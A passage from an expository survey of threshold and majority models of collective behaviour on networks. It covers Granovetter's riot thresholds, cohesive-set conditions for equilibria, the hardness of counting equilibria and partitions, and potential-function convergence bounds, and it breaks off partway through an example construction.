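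Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins. A newspaper would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds are almost identical.

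In game terms, the first crowd has one equilibrium, in which everybody riots. The second crowd has two. Everybody rioting is still an equilibrium, because even the person with threshold 99 sees 99 others rioting. Changing one threshold adds an equilibrium with a single rioter, and a crowd that starts calm stops there.

The same sensitivity appears when Granovetter draws thresholds from a normal distribution with mean 25 and varies its standard deviation. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters gradually increases to about six. Just past that point, it jumps to nearly 100. Predicting an outcome from thresholds therefore requires the whole distribution, not just its average.

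Most of Granovetter's calculations assume that everyone sees everyone and counts them equally, but the paper also contains a weighted rule. Take a person with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 people are rioting and 52 are not. This person knows 20 of the 100, 15 of whom are rioting, and counts each friend twice. The rioters then count as 2 × 15 + 33 = 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. This is the weighted threshold rule with W1 = 63, W = 120 and q = 1/2.

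Granovetter presented thresholds as an alternative to game theory, which he thought dealt poorly with differences between people and with decisions made in response to earlier ones. This objection is weaker for games on networks, where each agent can have its own q_i and revise its choice each round. The equivalence of Adam and colleagues covers this case, so researchers need not choose between the two approaches.

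During the 1990s, game theorists studied coordination games between neighbours, often on lines and grids, and in 2000 Morris extended that work to networks in general. In Morris's model, infinitely many players each have a limited number of neighbours and share the same q. Morris defines the contagion threshold as the largest q for which option 1 can spread by best responses from some finite group to the whole population. On a line it is 1/2. On a square grid where each player has four neighbours it is 1/4, and adding the four diagonal neighbours raises it to 3/8. It never exceeds 1/2 on any network, because cohesive groups keep the other option. Both grid thresholds are below 1/2, so a finite minority of 1s can't take over either grid under the plain majority rule, however it is arranged.

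### Turning a threshold into a majority

To use a theorem about majorities on a model with unequal thresholds, we can add neighbours whose opinion never changes. Let θ_i be the weight on 1 that agent i must exceed, and W its total weight. The procedure is:

1. Find θ_i. If the model gives payoffs, work out q from the formula above and multiply it by W.
2. Calculate W − 2θ_i.
3. If the result is positive, give agent i an extra neighbour of that weight who always shows 1.
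4. If it is negative, make the extra neighbour always show 0, and drop the minus sign from the weight.

Agent i then follows the plain weighted majority, because W1 + (W − 2θ_i) > W − W1 simplifies to W1 > θ_i.

An agent with neighbours of weights 5, 2 and 2 who needs more than a third of the total weight to show 1 has threshold θ_i = 3. The equivalent majority model adds a neighbour of weight 9 − 2 × 3 = 3 who always shows 1. If only one neighbour of weight 2 shows 1, the vote is 2 + 3 = 5 against 7, and the agent shows 0. If only the two neighbours of weight 2 show 1, the vote is 7 against 5, and the agent shows 1. The threshold rule gives the same choices, since 2 is below 3 and 4 is above it.

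The fixed neighbours can be ordinary agents that follow the majority rule. An agent stays at 1 if it is paired with a partner that also starts at 1, and the link between them is heavier than all the agent's other links combined. Both then follow the majority rule without ever changing opinion. One such pair at 1 and another at 0 are enough for a whole network, so a weighted threshold model with n agents becomes a weighted majority model with at most n + 4 agents.

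Adam and colleagues have a version for equal weights, called symmetric expansion. An agent with d_i neighbours and threshold k_i gets d_i + 1 fixed neighbours, of whom k_i show 0 and the rest show 1. With five neighbours and a threshold of 2, the agent gets two fixed 0s and four fixed 1s. It now has eleven neighbours and needs six for a majority, so it takes two real neighbours at 1 to reach that number. Each fixed neighbour keeps its opinion because it has two followers of its own, who start with the same opinion and always outvote agent i. This method needs more agents than the shared pairs, adding 18 in this example, but it removes all ties. It also attaches each new group by a single link, so a network without loops still has none. Theorems about trees therefore still apply, whereas the shared pairs would create loops.

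The translation is exact only if the added agents start with their assigned opinions, because the larger network's other starting states don't correspond to any state of the original model. A theorem that covers every starting state on every network carries over because it covers the relevant states, but a theorem about random starting opinions generally doesn't. For instance, majority agents on some network may nearly always reach consensus from a random start, but adding one agent fixed at 0 and another fixed at 1 makes consensus impossible.

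The step also works backwards. If an agent in a threshold model never changes its opinion, we can delete it. If that opinion is 1, we lower each neighbour's threshold by the weight the neighbour gave the agent, and if it is 0, we leave the thresholds unchanged.

Bootstrap percolation, which physicists introduced in 1979 to study disordered magnets, activates a site once a fixed number r of its neighbours are active. The linear threshold model is the standard model of viral marketing.

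| Model | States | Weights | Threshold for the second state | Can agents switch back? | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority | 0, 1 | symmetric | half of total weight | yes | one at a time or simultaneous |
| Zero-temperature Ising | −1, +1 | symmetric | half, shifted for everyone by the field | yes | one at a time |
| Majority automaton | 0, 1 | equal | half of neighbours | yes | simultaneous |
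| Riot thresholds | out, in | equal, or heavier for friends | each person's own | no | simultaneous |
| Bootstrap percolation | inactive, active | equal | r neighbours for everyone | no, except in a two-way version | simultaneous |
| Contagion game | 0, 1 | equal | share q for everyone | yes | simultaneous |
| Coordination game with own q_i | 0, 1 | equal or symmetric | each agent's own share | yes | simultaneous |
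| Linear threshold (viral marketing) | inactive, active | may differ by direction | random for each agent | no | simultaneous |

### Models in which nobody goes back

The most common mistake when borrowing results is to overlook the column on switching back. In many threshold models, agents never abandon the new option once they adopt it. That makes sense for hearing a rumour or buying a durable product, but an opinion can change again.

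The best-known one-way results come from *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003). A company can give free samples to a limited number of people and wants as many others as possible to adopt the product. Kempe and colleagues choose the recipients one by one, each time adding the person who raises the expected number of adopters most. They prove that this method achieves at least about 63% of the best possible result.

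The proof requires diminishing returns, meaning that an extra recipient must add less to a large group than to a small one. Kempe and colleagues get this by drawing each agent's threshold at random between 0 and 1, so that every unit of active weight around an agent adds equally to its chance of having adopted. With a fixed threshold, returns can increase. For an agent who needs two active neighbours, the first has no effect and the second triggers adoption. Kempe and colleagues show that with a fixed threshold such as 1/2, no efficient method can guarantee any worthwhile fraction of the best result, unless P = NP. The 63% guarantee therefore fails for the majority rule even if no agent ever changes back.

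A separate problem is that agents can return to 0 under the majority rule but not in a one-way model. Suppose one agent at the centre of a star is linked to five others, who have no other links. The centre starts at 1 and the rest at 0. In a one-way model, all five copy the centre, and everyone ends at 1. Under the majority rule with simultaneous updating, the five move to 1 while the centre moves to 0, because all five of its neighbours hold 0. They then swap opinions every round for ever. If agents move one at a time and the centre goes first, everyone ends at 0. The centre keeps its opinion only if at least three of the five have switched to 1 before its turn.

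A one-way process can also stop in a state that isn't an equilibrium. If only agent 3 in the two triangles starts at 1, no other agent switches, and a one-way model leaves agent 3 at 1 although all its neighbours are at 0. Irfan and Ortiz (2018) raise this objection to viral-marketing models in *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks*. They propose a game that allows negative weights and counts only equilibria as outcomes.

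When all weights are positive, the one-way result still applies if no agent who starts at 1 would want to switch to 0. Agents at 0 may join, but this can only increase the weight on 1 around everyone else, so no agent at 1 will ever want to switch. The one-way and reversible processes then go through the same steps and end in the same place. In the star, starting only the centre at 1 fails this condition, but starting the centre and three of the others at 1 meets it, and the remaining two join under either model.

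Granovetter's crowd passes because nobody is rioting at the start, so nobody could want to stop. The example therefore works equally well in models with and without reversal. A campaign whose first supporters are permanently committed also passes if the model treats them as fixed agents.

When the test fails, the one-way model still gives an upper limit on how far opinion 1 spreads. If both processes start from the same state and use the same joining rule and positive weights, the reversible process never has a 1 where the one-way process has a 0 at the same step. So an opinion that fails to spread when nobody can abandon it will also fail when people can. An opinion that spreads in the one-way model may still fail to spread in the reversible one, as the star shows.

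Morris proves that the contagion threshold is the same whether or not players can switch back, but the reversible process may need a larger starting group. Take a line where one neighbour at 1 is enough for a player to choose 1. If players cannot switch back, option 1 spreads steadily from a single starter. If they can, and all move at the same time, the players it reaches keep alternating between 0 and 1. Two adjacent starters keep each other at 1, and option 1 spreads steadily from them in both versions.

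A reversible process can also be rewritten as a one-way process on a bigger network. This network contains a copy of every agent for every round, and each copy responds to its neighbours' copies from the round before. Each copy decides only once, so it never reverses its decision. Adam and colleagues accept that such simulations are feasible and useful, but note that existing one-way theorems don't establish how the reversible process behaves in the long run. The copies cover a fixed number of rounds, so they can't capture the whole of a two-cycle, which repeats forever.

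Even when the one-way result applies, it can depend on agents never making mistakes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let Granovetter's rioters go home and made their choices slightly random, using the S-shaped curve that physicists use for temperature. At one setting, where agents departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, much of the unpredictability that Granovetter had found disappeared. A crowd with nobody at threshold 1 is stuck only until somebody joins by mistake, and then the people with threshold 2 follow. The drop from 100 rioters to one is correct for agents who apply their thresholds exactly, but it is weak evidence about how often real crowds stall.

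## Finding the equilibria

Thresholds and payoffs determine what one agent does when its neighbours' opinions are fixed. In an equilibrium, every agent's opinion must be a best response to its neighbours' opinions. Checking every assignment of opinions becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, since six agents have 64 possible assignments and forty have about a trillion. Measuring how much weight each group in the network places on its own members gives a much quicker test.

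### Both camps must be cohesive

Let the 1-camp be the agents who show 1 and the 0-camp those who show 0. A set of agents is cohesive if every member receives at least half of its influence weight from inside the set. In the basic model, which has no private beliefs,

**an assignment is an equilibrium exactly when each camp is either cohesive or empty.**

To prove this, take an agent in the 1-camp that receives weight W1 from its own camp and W0 from the 0-camp, for a total of W. Its opinion is a best response when W1 ≥ W0, which is equivalent to W1 ≥ W/2. So everyone in the 1-camp plays a best response exactly when the 1-camp is cohesive. By symmetry, the same holds for the 0-camp. In a consensus, one camp is empty and the other contains everyone, so both consensus states are always equilibria.

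Mei and colleagues state the result for any number of ordered opinions, using *maximal* cohesive sets. A cohesive set is maximal if no agent outside it gets more than half of its weight from the set's members. For example, on a five-point rating scale, the agents at 2 or below and the agents at 3 or above must each form a maximal cohesive set at equilibrium, and the same holds for every other split between the lowest and highest ratings in use.

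With two opinions, we need to test only one camp. If the 1-camp is a maximal cohesive set, no agent in the 0-camp receives more than half of its weight from the 1-camp, so the 0-camp is cohesive too. A group can therefore hold one opinion in equilibrium while everyone else holds the other exactly when it is a maximal cohesive set.

We can enlarge a cohesive set until it is maximal by repeatedly adding any outsider who receives more than half of its weight from the set. In the two triangles with w = 1, the pair {1, 2} is cohesive because each member receives one of its two units from the other. Agent 3 receives two of its three units from the pair, so it joins. Agent 4 receives only one of its three units from the enlarged set, so the process stops at {1, 2, 3}, which is a camp in a split equilibrium.

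A network has a split equilibrium exactly when it contains two cohesive sets with no member in common. The two camps of a split equilibrium are such sets, which proves one direction. *Internal partitions of 5-regular and 8-regular graphs* (Lin and Zeng, 2026) includes a short proof of the other direction for networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, and the proof also works with influence weights. Call the two sets U and V. Among the agents in neither set, add to U anyone who receives at least half of its weight from U, and repeat until nobody else qualifies. Then put all the remaining agents in V. Each of them receives less than half of its weight from U, so it receives more than half from V. Neither set has lost members, so the original members of both sets and the agents added to U still receive at least half of their weight from their own set. Both camps are therefore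 cohesive, and the result is a split equilibrium.

### The two triangles, and what ties do

We can now find all the equilibria of the six-agent network for any link weight w between agents 3 and 4.

Agents 1 and 2 must agree. If they disagreed, agent 3 would side with one of them, and the other would disagree with both its neighbours. Agents 5 and 6 must agree for the same reason. That leaves two cases.

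- **Agents 3 and 4 disagree.** Agent 3 then needs agents 1 and 2 on its side, since otherwise all its neighbours would be against it. It has weight 2 for its opinion and w against, so this works only if w ≤ 2. The same holds for agent 4, and the result is a split by triangle.
- **Agents 3 and 4 agree.** Agents 1 and 2 may agree with them or not. If they don't, agent 3 has weight w for its opinion and 2 against, so this works only if w ≥ 2. Agents 1 and 2 each have one neighbour for and one against, which is a tie. Again, the same holds for agents 4, 5 and 6.

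| Link weight w | Number of equilibria | Which they are | Strict ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | 4 | both consensus states, both splits by triangle | all 4 |
| exactly 2 | 10 | those above and those below | the 2 consensus states |
| above 2 | 8 | both consensus states; {1, 2}, {5, 6} or {3, 4} against the rest, with either opinion | the 2 consensus states |

The split by triangle therefore stops being an equilibrium when w exceeds 2. At w = 1, it is one of four strict equilibria. At w = 3, consensus is the only strict equilibrium, but the pair {1, 2} can still disagree with the other four agents because each member faces a tie and keeps its opinion.

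That survival depends entirely on the tie rule. If agents toss a coin when tied, agent 1 or agent 2 eventually flips, and the other then disagrees with both its neighbours and flips too. Under Morris's rule that a tied agent chooses 1, the pair survives if it shows 1 and breaks up if it shows 0. Under Adam and colleagues' rule that a tied agent chooses 0, the opposite happens.

The result is equally sensitive to the weights. If the link between agents 1 and 2 has weight 0.99 instead of 1, each receives less than half of its weight from the other, and the split is no longer an equilibrium. With weight 1.01, each receives more than half, and the split becomes a strict equilibrium. Nobody can measure influence that precisely, so a modeller should count strict and tied equilibria separately and be wary of any conclusion that depends on the tied ones.

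### Unequal thresholds

Suppose agent i needs at least a share q_i of its neighbours' weight on 1 before it will show 1. The same proof then shows that each agent i in the 1-camp must receive at least a share q_i of its weight from its own camp, and each agent i in the 0-camp must receive at least 1 − q_i from its own.

In Morris's model, all players have the same threshold q. He defines the cohesion of a group as the smallest share of neighbours that any member has inside the group. If the 1-camp has cohesion c1 and the 0-camp has cohesion c0, the split is an equilibrium whenever q is at least 1 − c0 and at most c1. Calculating c0 and c1 for a proposed split therefore gives every threshold at which it would last.

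In the two triangles, the agents at the ends of the link have the smallest share of their weight inside their own triangle, so each triangle has cohesion 2/(2 + w). At w = 1 this is 2/3, and the split lasts for any q from 1/3 to 2/3. The two firms described earlier needed 60% of their partners on technology 1 before they would use it. If six such firms form the two triangles, the triangle on technology 1 holds only while 2/(2 + w) ≥ 0.6, or w ≤ 4/3. The triangle on technology 0 could hold until w = 3, but firm 3 would leave technology 1 once w exceeded 4/3.

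Ye and colleagues write the same condition in terms of payoffs. In the earlier example, where matching on 1 earns 2 and matching on 0 earns 1, each member of the 1-camp needs at least a third of its weight inside the camp, and each member of the 0-camp needs at least two thirds. At w = 1, agent 4 has exactly two thirds of its weight inside the 0-camp, so it would switch if the payoff for matching on 1 were any higher.

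Morris also shows when splits exist in infinite populations. If everyone above a horizontal line on a square grid shows 1 and everyone below it shows 0, each player next to the line has three of four neighbours on its own side. Both camps therefore have cohesion 3/4, and the split lasts for any q from 1/4 to 3/4. More generally, Morris proves that a split exists whenever q is strictly between the contagion threshold and one minus that threshold, if the number of players within n steps of anyone grows less than exponentially with n. The grid's contagion threshold is 1/4, so the theorem gives the same range as the horizontal line, apart from the endpoints.

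Under the same growth condition, a split always exists at q = 1/2. On an infinite line, a player at the border between the camps has one neighbour in each camp, so every such split depends on a tie. A finite network may have no split, as the complete graph below shows.

### The smallest and largest equilibria

When agents have private beliefs, a consensus may no longer be an equilibrium, so we can't always start from one. The camp test still works if we count each agent's belief as an imaginary neighbour, as before, but it only checks a proposed assignment.

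Ferraioli and colleagues give a procedure that finds an equilibrium without any guessing:

1. Start with everyone at 0.
2. Look for an agent at 0 who would strictly lower its cost by showing 1, and switch it.
3. Repeat until there is no such agent.

The final state is an equilibrium. No agent at 0 wants to switch, because the procedure stops only when none does. Every agent at 1 preferred 1 when it switched, and the total weight of its neighbors at 1 has not decreased since, so it still prefers 1.

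The equilibrium this procedure reaches is also the smallest, meaning that every agent who shows 1 in it shows 1 in all the others too. Let E be any other equilibrium. We show that every agent who shows 1 during the procedure also shows 1 in E. This is true at the start, when nobody shows 1. Suppose it is still true when agent i is about to switch. Agent i prefers 1 given the agents who have switched so far. Those agents all show 1 in E, perhaps along with others, so at least as much weight around i is on 1 in E, and i prefers 1 there too. Since E is an equilibrium, i shows 1 in E. The claim therefore holds after every switch.

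Starting with everyone at 1 and letting agents switch down in the same way gives the largest equilibrium, whose 1-camp contains that of every other. Every equilibrium lies between the smallest and the largest. Any agent who shows the same opinion in both shows it in every equilibrium, so if the two coincide, there is only one equilibrium.

The procedure is fast because each agent switches at most once per run. If we keep a running total of the weight of each agent's neighbours who show 1, an agent's switch changes only its neighbours' totals, so the work grows in proportion to the number of links. The argument holds for asymmetric weights, but only if they are positive. An agent who wants to differ from a neighbour may prefer to switch back to 0 after that neighbour switches to 1, and some networks with such agents have no equilibrium. For symmetric weights, the potential function in the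 next part gives a separate proof that an equilibrium exists.

### An example with opposed preferences

Suppose that, in the two triangles with all links at weight 1, agents 1, 2 and 3 prefer opinion 1 and agents 4, 5 and 6 prefer opinion 0. In the discrete preference game, an agent's own preference counts as much as α/(1 − α) neighbours, where α is the importance of that preference.

At α = 0.7, a preference counts as much as 2.33 neighbours. Starting from everyone at 0, the procedure runs as follows.

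| Agent | Support for 1 | Support for 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 (own preference) | 2 | switches to 1 |
| 2 | 1 + 2.33 | 1 | switches to 1 |
| 3 | 2 + 2.33 | 1 | switches to 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 + 2.33 | stays at 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 + 2.33 | stays at 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 + 2.33 | stays at 0 |

If everyone starts at 1, agents 5 and 6 switch to 0, agent 4 follows, and agents 1, 2 and 3 stay at 1. Both runs end with one triangle at 1 and the other at 0, so this is the only equilibrium.

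At α = 0.6, a preference counts for only as much as 1.5 neighbours. If everyone shows 0, agent 1's preference for 1 is outweighed by its two neighbours, and agent 3's by its three. Nobody switches, so consensus on 0 is the smallest equilibrium. By the same reasoning, consensus on 1 is the largest. The split is also an equilibrium, since agent 3 has two neighbours and its own preference supporting its opinion, a total weight of 3.5, and only one neighbour against.

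There are no other equilibria. At this α, agents 1 to 3 each show 1 if any neighbour does, so in equilibrium all three must show the same opinion. The same is true of agents 4 to 6 with opinion 0. The only remaining candidate is the reversed split, in which every agent shows the opinion it doesn't prefer. This is not an equilibrium because agent 3 would have weight 2 for 0 and 1 + 1.5 for 1, so it would switch to 1.

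The change comes at α = 2/3, where a preference counts as much as two neighbours. Agents 1, 2, 5 and 6 have only two neighbours each, so just above this value they follow their own preference even when both neighbours disagree. Agent 3 has three neighbours and wouldn't abandon a consensus on 0 by itself until α passed 3/4, but it switches at a lower α because agents 1 and 2 switch first.

### How the equilibria fit together

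The upward and downward runs work because best responses are monotone, meaning that an agent never becomes less inclined to show 1 when more of its neighbours show it. *Opinion Dynamics with Median Aggregation* (Berenbrink, Hoefer and colleagues, 2025) uses monotonicity to describe all the equilibria of a richer game. Agents in that game hold opinions on a numerical scale and care about their own fixed opinion, their neighbours' opinions and the median opinion of the whole population. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a standard result about monotone functions, the equilibria form a complete lattice, so any two have a smallest equilibrium above them and a largest one below them.

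With two opinions, we can find the smallest equilibrium above two others by setting each agent to 1 if it shows 1 in either of them, and to 0 otherwise, and then running the upward procedure. In the basic model with w = 1, combining the split where the first triangle shows 1 with the split where the second triangle shows 1 gives consensus on 1.

The method also works from any starting state. Berenbrink and colleagues let agents move only upwards until nobody wants to, and then only downwards. With two opinions, this ends in the largest equilibrium that agents can reach from that start by moving one at a time. No sequence of best responses can take anyone above the state at the end of the upward phase, and the downward phase stops at the largest equilibrium below it. Reversing the phases gives the smallest reachable equilibrium. In one family of networks, the number of reachable equilibria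 grows exponentially with the number of agents.

For the basic model, the smallest and largest equilibria are the two consensus states, which we already knew about. The procedure therefore stops immediately in both directions and doesn't show whether any equilibria have split opinions.

### How many equilibria there can be

Adam and colleagues show that the number of equilibria varies widely even on a ring, where each agent has two neighbours. If every agent shows 1 when at least one neighbour does, the only two equilibria are all 0 and all 1, because a single agent showing 1 leads both its neighbours to show 1, then their neighbours, and so on around the ring.

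If the thresholds repeat in the order 1, 1, 2, pairs of agents who each need one neighbour showing 1 alternate with single agents who need two. The members of a pair must agree, because if one shows 1, the other must too. The agent between two pairs shows 1 only if its neighbours in both pairs do, so one pair's opinion doesn't affect the next pair's. Each pair can therefore show either opinion independently, which gives 2^(n/3) equilibria for n agents, or 1,024 for a ring of thirty.

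Under the plain majority rule with no private beliefs, an assignment of opinions on a ring is an equilibrium exactly when every agent agrees with at least one neighbour. A ring of thirty agents has 1,860,500 equilibria. Only the two consensus states are strict equilibria, because wherever the two opinions meet, the agents on both sides of the border have one neighbour of each opinion and so are tied between them.

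Networks made of linked triangles can have many strict equilibria. Suppose we link ten triangles in a row so that every agent has at most one neighbour outside its own triangle, and set all weights to 1. The three agents in each triangle can then share either opinion, whatever the opinions in the other triangles, so the thirty agents have 2^10 = 1,024 strict equilibria.

Listing every equilibrium is therefore infeasible in many large networks. We were able to count the equilibria for the ring, but Adam and colleagues prove that counting them is #P-complete in general. The class #P contains counting problems in which any one solution is easy to check, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as any in the class.

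The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of pairs of variables, and it is true if both variables in at least one pair are true. Counting the ways to make such a formula true is known to be #P-complete. The network has agents for the variables, the pairs and the formula's truth value, with three copies of each.

If an assignment makes the formula true, it corresponds to exactly one equilibrium. If it makes the formula false but sets at least one variable to true, it corresponds to eight. In each of the three copies, the verdict agent and one or more pair agents can keep each other at 1, or all of them can stay at 0, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 possibilities. The assignment with every variable false corresponds to one equilibrium. With v variables and s ways to make the formula true, the network has

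s + 8 · (2^v − s − 1) + 1

equilibria. For a single pair of variables, v = 2 and s = 1, so there are 18. Anyone who could count the equilibria could work out s.

The construction still works if every agent has the same threshold of 2, so the difficulty comes from the network, not from differences between agents. Counting the equilibria is easy on a complete graph, where all agents are neighbours.

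### Deciding whether a network can be split

A simpler question is whether any split equilibrium exists. With equal weights, a split equilibrium in the basic model is a division of the network into two non-empty parts such that everyone has at least as many neighbours in their own part as in the other. Graph theorists call this a *satisfactory partition*, *friendly partition* or *internal partition*. According to *The Satisfactory Partition Problem* (2020), Gerber and Kobler introduced the problem of deciding whether a network has such a partition, and it is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for all networks would therefore give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

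Under the plain majority rule, a connected network has more than two equilibria exactly when it has a split. Counting its equilibria is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether it has a split, which is NP-complete. The proof by Adam and colleagues doesn't directly apply to this rule because it uses thresholds that aren't always half.

Many particular networks are easy, however:

- **Complete graphs have no split.** In a camp of size s out of n agents, each member has s − 1 neighbours inside and n − s outside. The camp needs s − 1 ≥ n − s, and the other camp needs n − s − 1 ≥ s. Adding the two gives n − 2 ≥ n, which is impossible.
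- **Stars have no split.** Every outer agent has only the centre as a neighbour and must agree with it.
- **Other trees always have a split.** We can cut a link between two agents who each have another neighbour. Each of them then has at least one neighbour on its own side and exactly one on the other.
- **Rings of four or more agents have a split**, because we can cut them into two stretches of at least two agents.

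Fast methods also exist for the wider class of graphs with bounded cliquewidth, a measure of structural complexity. For networks in general, *Faster exponential algorithms for cut problems via geometric data structures* (2025) gives an algorithm that is faster than trying every assignment. It divides the agents into two halves and lists every way of splitting each half into two sides. For each split, it records how far each agent's neighbours in that half favour the agent's own side, then searches for a pair of entries, one from each list, that satisfies every agent. With forty agents, each list has about a million entries, compared with a trillion possible assignments. The lists double in length with every two extra agents, so the method doesn't help much with large networks.

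A regular graph is a network in which every agent has the same number r of neighbours. Matt DeVos asked whether, for each r, all but finitely many regular graphs have a split. The answer is yes for r = 3, 4 and 6, and for r = 3 the only exceptions are the complete graph on four agents and the network in which three agents each link to all of another three. In October 2026, Lin and Zeng proved that every regular graph with r = 5 or r = 8 and at least ten million agents has a split. They cut the network into two equal halves with as few links as possible between them, prove that each half contains a cohesive set, and extend the two sets to a split by the argument given earlier. The smallest unsettled case is r = 7.

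Random networks usually have splits too. *Bisection width, max-cut and internal partitions of 5-regular graphs* (2025) cites a proof that almost all r-regular graphs have a split when r is even. It also cites a result by Minzer, Sah and Sawhney for networks where each pair of agents is linked with probability 1/2. With high probability, such a network has a split into equal halves in which every agent's margin in favour of its own side is at least a constant times √n. The complete graph has no split, although it has only about twice as many links.

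Networks whose only equilibria are consensus therefore seem to be unusual among regular and random graphs, at least when agents give their neighbours equal weight. But a split equilibrium can exist even if the agents never reach it.

### Cohesive sets in richer models

Several recent papers adapt the cohesion test to agents who don't all follow a majority. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance*, study groups whose members publicly endorse something they all privately know to be untrue. Opinions are whole numbers on a scale, and everyone recognises the same number θ as the truth. Each agent has one cost for disagreeing with its neighbours and another for straying from θ, and it can move only to an opinion that raises neither cost.

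Besides consensus, the equilibria are the states in which the agents at or below z form a strictly cohesive set for every z below θ, and the agents at or above z do so for every z above θ. A set is strictly cohesive if it is empty or if every member receives more than half of its weight from inside the set. Agents at θ need no support, because any move would take them away from the truth. Agents below θ need more than a tie, because with a tie they could move towards the truth without facing more disagreement.

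Suppose the scale has only 0 and 1, the truth is 1, and the two triangles have w = 3. The 0-camp can be {1, 2} in the basic model but not here, because agents 1 and 2 each have a tie and can move to 1. Agents 3 and 4 can still show 0 while everyone else shows 1, because each receives 3 of its 5 units of weight from the other. Five of the basic model's eight equilibria remain: both consensus states, and the splits in which {3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 4} or {3, 4, 5, 6} show 0. Agents 3 and 4, the most strongly linked pair, show the false opinion in all three splits.

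*Equilibria and Consensus in Mixed Weighted-Average and Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* (Cheng and Mei, 2026) mixes agents who take the weighted average with agents who take the weighted median, on a continuous scale. In the paper's cohesive sets, a median agent must have at least half of its weight inside the set, but an averaging agent must have all of it there, because any outside influence would pull its average away from the group's opinion.

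In an equilibrium without consensus, the agents with the highest opinion must form such a set, and so must those with the lowest. Each averaging agent in between must hold the weighted average of its neighbours' opinions. Each median agent in between must place at least half its weight on opinions at or above its own, and at least half on opinions at or below it.

Cheng and Mei prove that the group reaches consensus from every starting state exactly when no two of these sets are disjoint. In the two triangles with w = 1, the effect of an averaging agent depends on its position:

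- **If only agent 1 averages,** nothing changes, because all of its weight is already inside its triangle.
- **If only agent 3 averages,** its triangle is no longer cohesive, but the pair {1, 2} still is, with a tie. Agents 1 and 2 can stay at 1 and agents 4, 5 and 6 at 0, while agent 3 sits at 2/3.
- **If agents 1 and 3 both average,** any cohesive set that contains either of them must contain agents 1 to 4 and at least one of agents 5 and 6. This leaves at most one agent outside, who can't form a cohesive set alone. Agent 2 can't belong to a cohesive set without them, and {4, 5, 6} doesn't contain two disjoint cohesive sets. So the group always reaches consensus.

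Turning a median agent into an averaging one cannot create a new cohesive set, so it cannot make consensus harder to guarantee. In simulations on four kinds of network with 100 agents, near-consensus was at least as frequent with more averaging agents, though some runs did not follow this pattern.

*Convergence Analysis of Weighted Median Opinion Dynamics with Higher-Order Effects* (2026) extends cohesive sets to agents who respond to groups as well as to individuals. It pairs a cohesive set of agents with a cohesive collection of groups, and this pair keeps its members' opinions within a limited range. With group influence, a modeller no longer has to assume that two neighbours who always act together count as much as two who decide separately.

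## Checking convergence when agents move one at a time

A network can have several equilibria, and its agents may still never reach one. For example, when A and B move together, they keep swapping opinions. If agents revise one at a time and influence is symmetric, the process always stops. The proof assigns the whole network a single number that falls with every move.

### A number that falls with every move

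The number is the total weight of the links whose two ends disagree. If agents have private beliefs, we add each agent's belief cost:

Φ(x) = the sum of w_ij over all linked pairs that disagree + the sum of (x_i − b_i)² over all agents.

Ferraioli and colleagues prove that Φ is a potential function, meaning that when one agent switches, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's own cost.

- Links that don't touch i stay as they were.
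- The links that touch i and disagree have a total weight equal to i's disagreement cost, so this part of Φ changes by the same amount as that cost.
- Among the belief costs, only i's changes.

The second step requires symmetric weights. The link between i and j appears once in Φ, with one weight, which must be correct whether i or j moves. If i and j influence each other unequally, no single weight is correct for both, and convergence can fail.

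Agents switch only when this lowers their cost, so every switch lowers Φ. The process therefore never returns to an earlier state, and since n agents have only 2^n possible states, it must stop. If every agent who can lower its cost by switching eventually gets a turn, the process stops only in an equilibrium. An equilibrium always exists, because no agent can lower its cost in a state where Φ is smallest.

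If the two triangles have w = 3, and agents 1, 2 and 3 start at opinion 1 and the rest at 0, then only the link between agents 3 and 4 joins agents with different opinions, so Φ = 3. Agent 3 has weight 2 behind its opinion and weight 3 against it. If it moves first, it switches to 0, which lowers both its cost and Φ from 3 to 2, because it now agrees with agent 4 and disagrees with agents 1 and 2. Agent 4 then has no reason to move, and agents 1 and 2 each face a tie, so the process stops.

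Φ is 0 at consensus, but no single agent can lower it from 2. Agents who toss coins to break ties can still reach consensus, as shown earlier. Φ stays at 2 when agent 1 switches opinion, then falls to 0 when agent 2 does the same. Φ never rises under either tie rule, but with coin tosses it can stay the same for many moves.

### How many moves it can take

The limit of 2^n moves is too weak to be useful. With weights of 1 and no private beliefs, there can't be more moves than links, because Φ is between 0 and the number of links and every move lowers it by at least 1. The two triangles with w = 1 therefore take at most 7 moves, and a hundred agents who are all linked to each other take at most 4,950.

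Private beliefs complicate this because they allow very small gains. An agent with belief 0.51 and four neighbours, two on each side, gains only 0.02 by switching from 0 to 1, and the gain shrinks further as the belief approaches 1/2. Ferraioli and colleagues solve this by replacing each belief with 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, chosen so that the agent makes the same choices whatever its neighbours do. Here 0.51 becomes 0.75, and the same switch lowers the potential Φ by 0.5. Because agents make the same moves in both games, any limit on the number of moves in the new game also applies to the original. In the new game, every move lowers Φ by at least 1/2, and Φ is at most the number of links plus the number of agents. The number of moves is therefore at most twice that sum.

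For weights with k decimal places, Ferraioli and colleagues multiply all costs by 10^k, which turns the weights into whole numbers, and then argue in the same way. The number of moves is at most of the order of

10^k · n² · w_max,

where w_max is the largest weight. For a hundred agents with weights up to 1, this gives about a million moves with two decimals and about ten billion with six. The limit is polynomial in the number of agents but exponential in the number of digits needed to write the weights down.

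### A chain that takes exponentially many moves

The dependence on digits is real. Ferraioli and colleagues build a network from units of six agents, A to F, and a seventh agent that acts as a switch. The link weights, up to a common scale, are:

- A–B: 1
- B–C: 2
- C–D: 3
- D–E, B–F and D–F: 4
- switch–B and switch–D: 4

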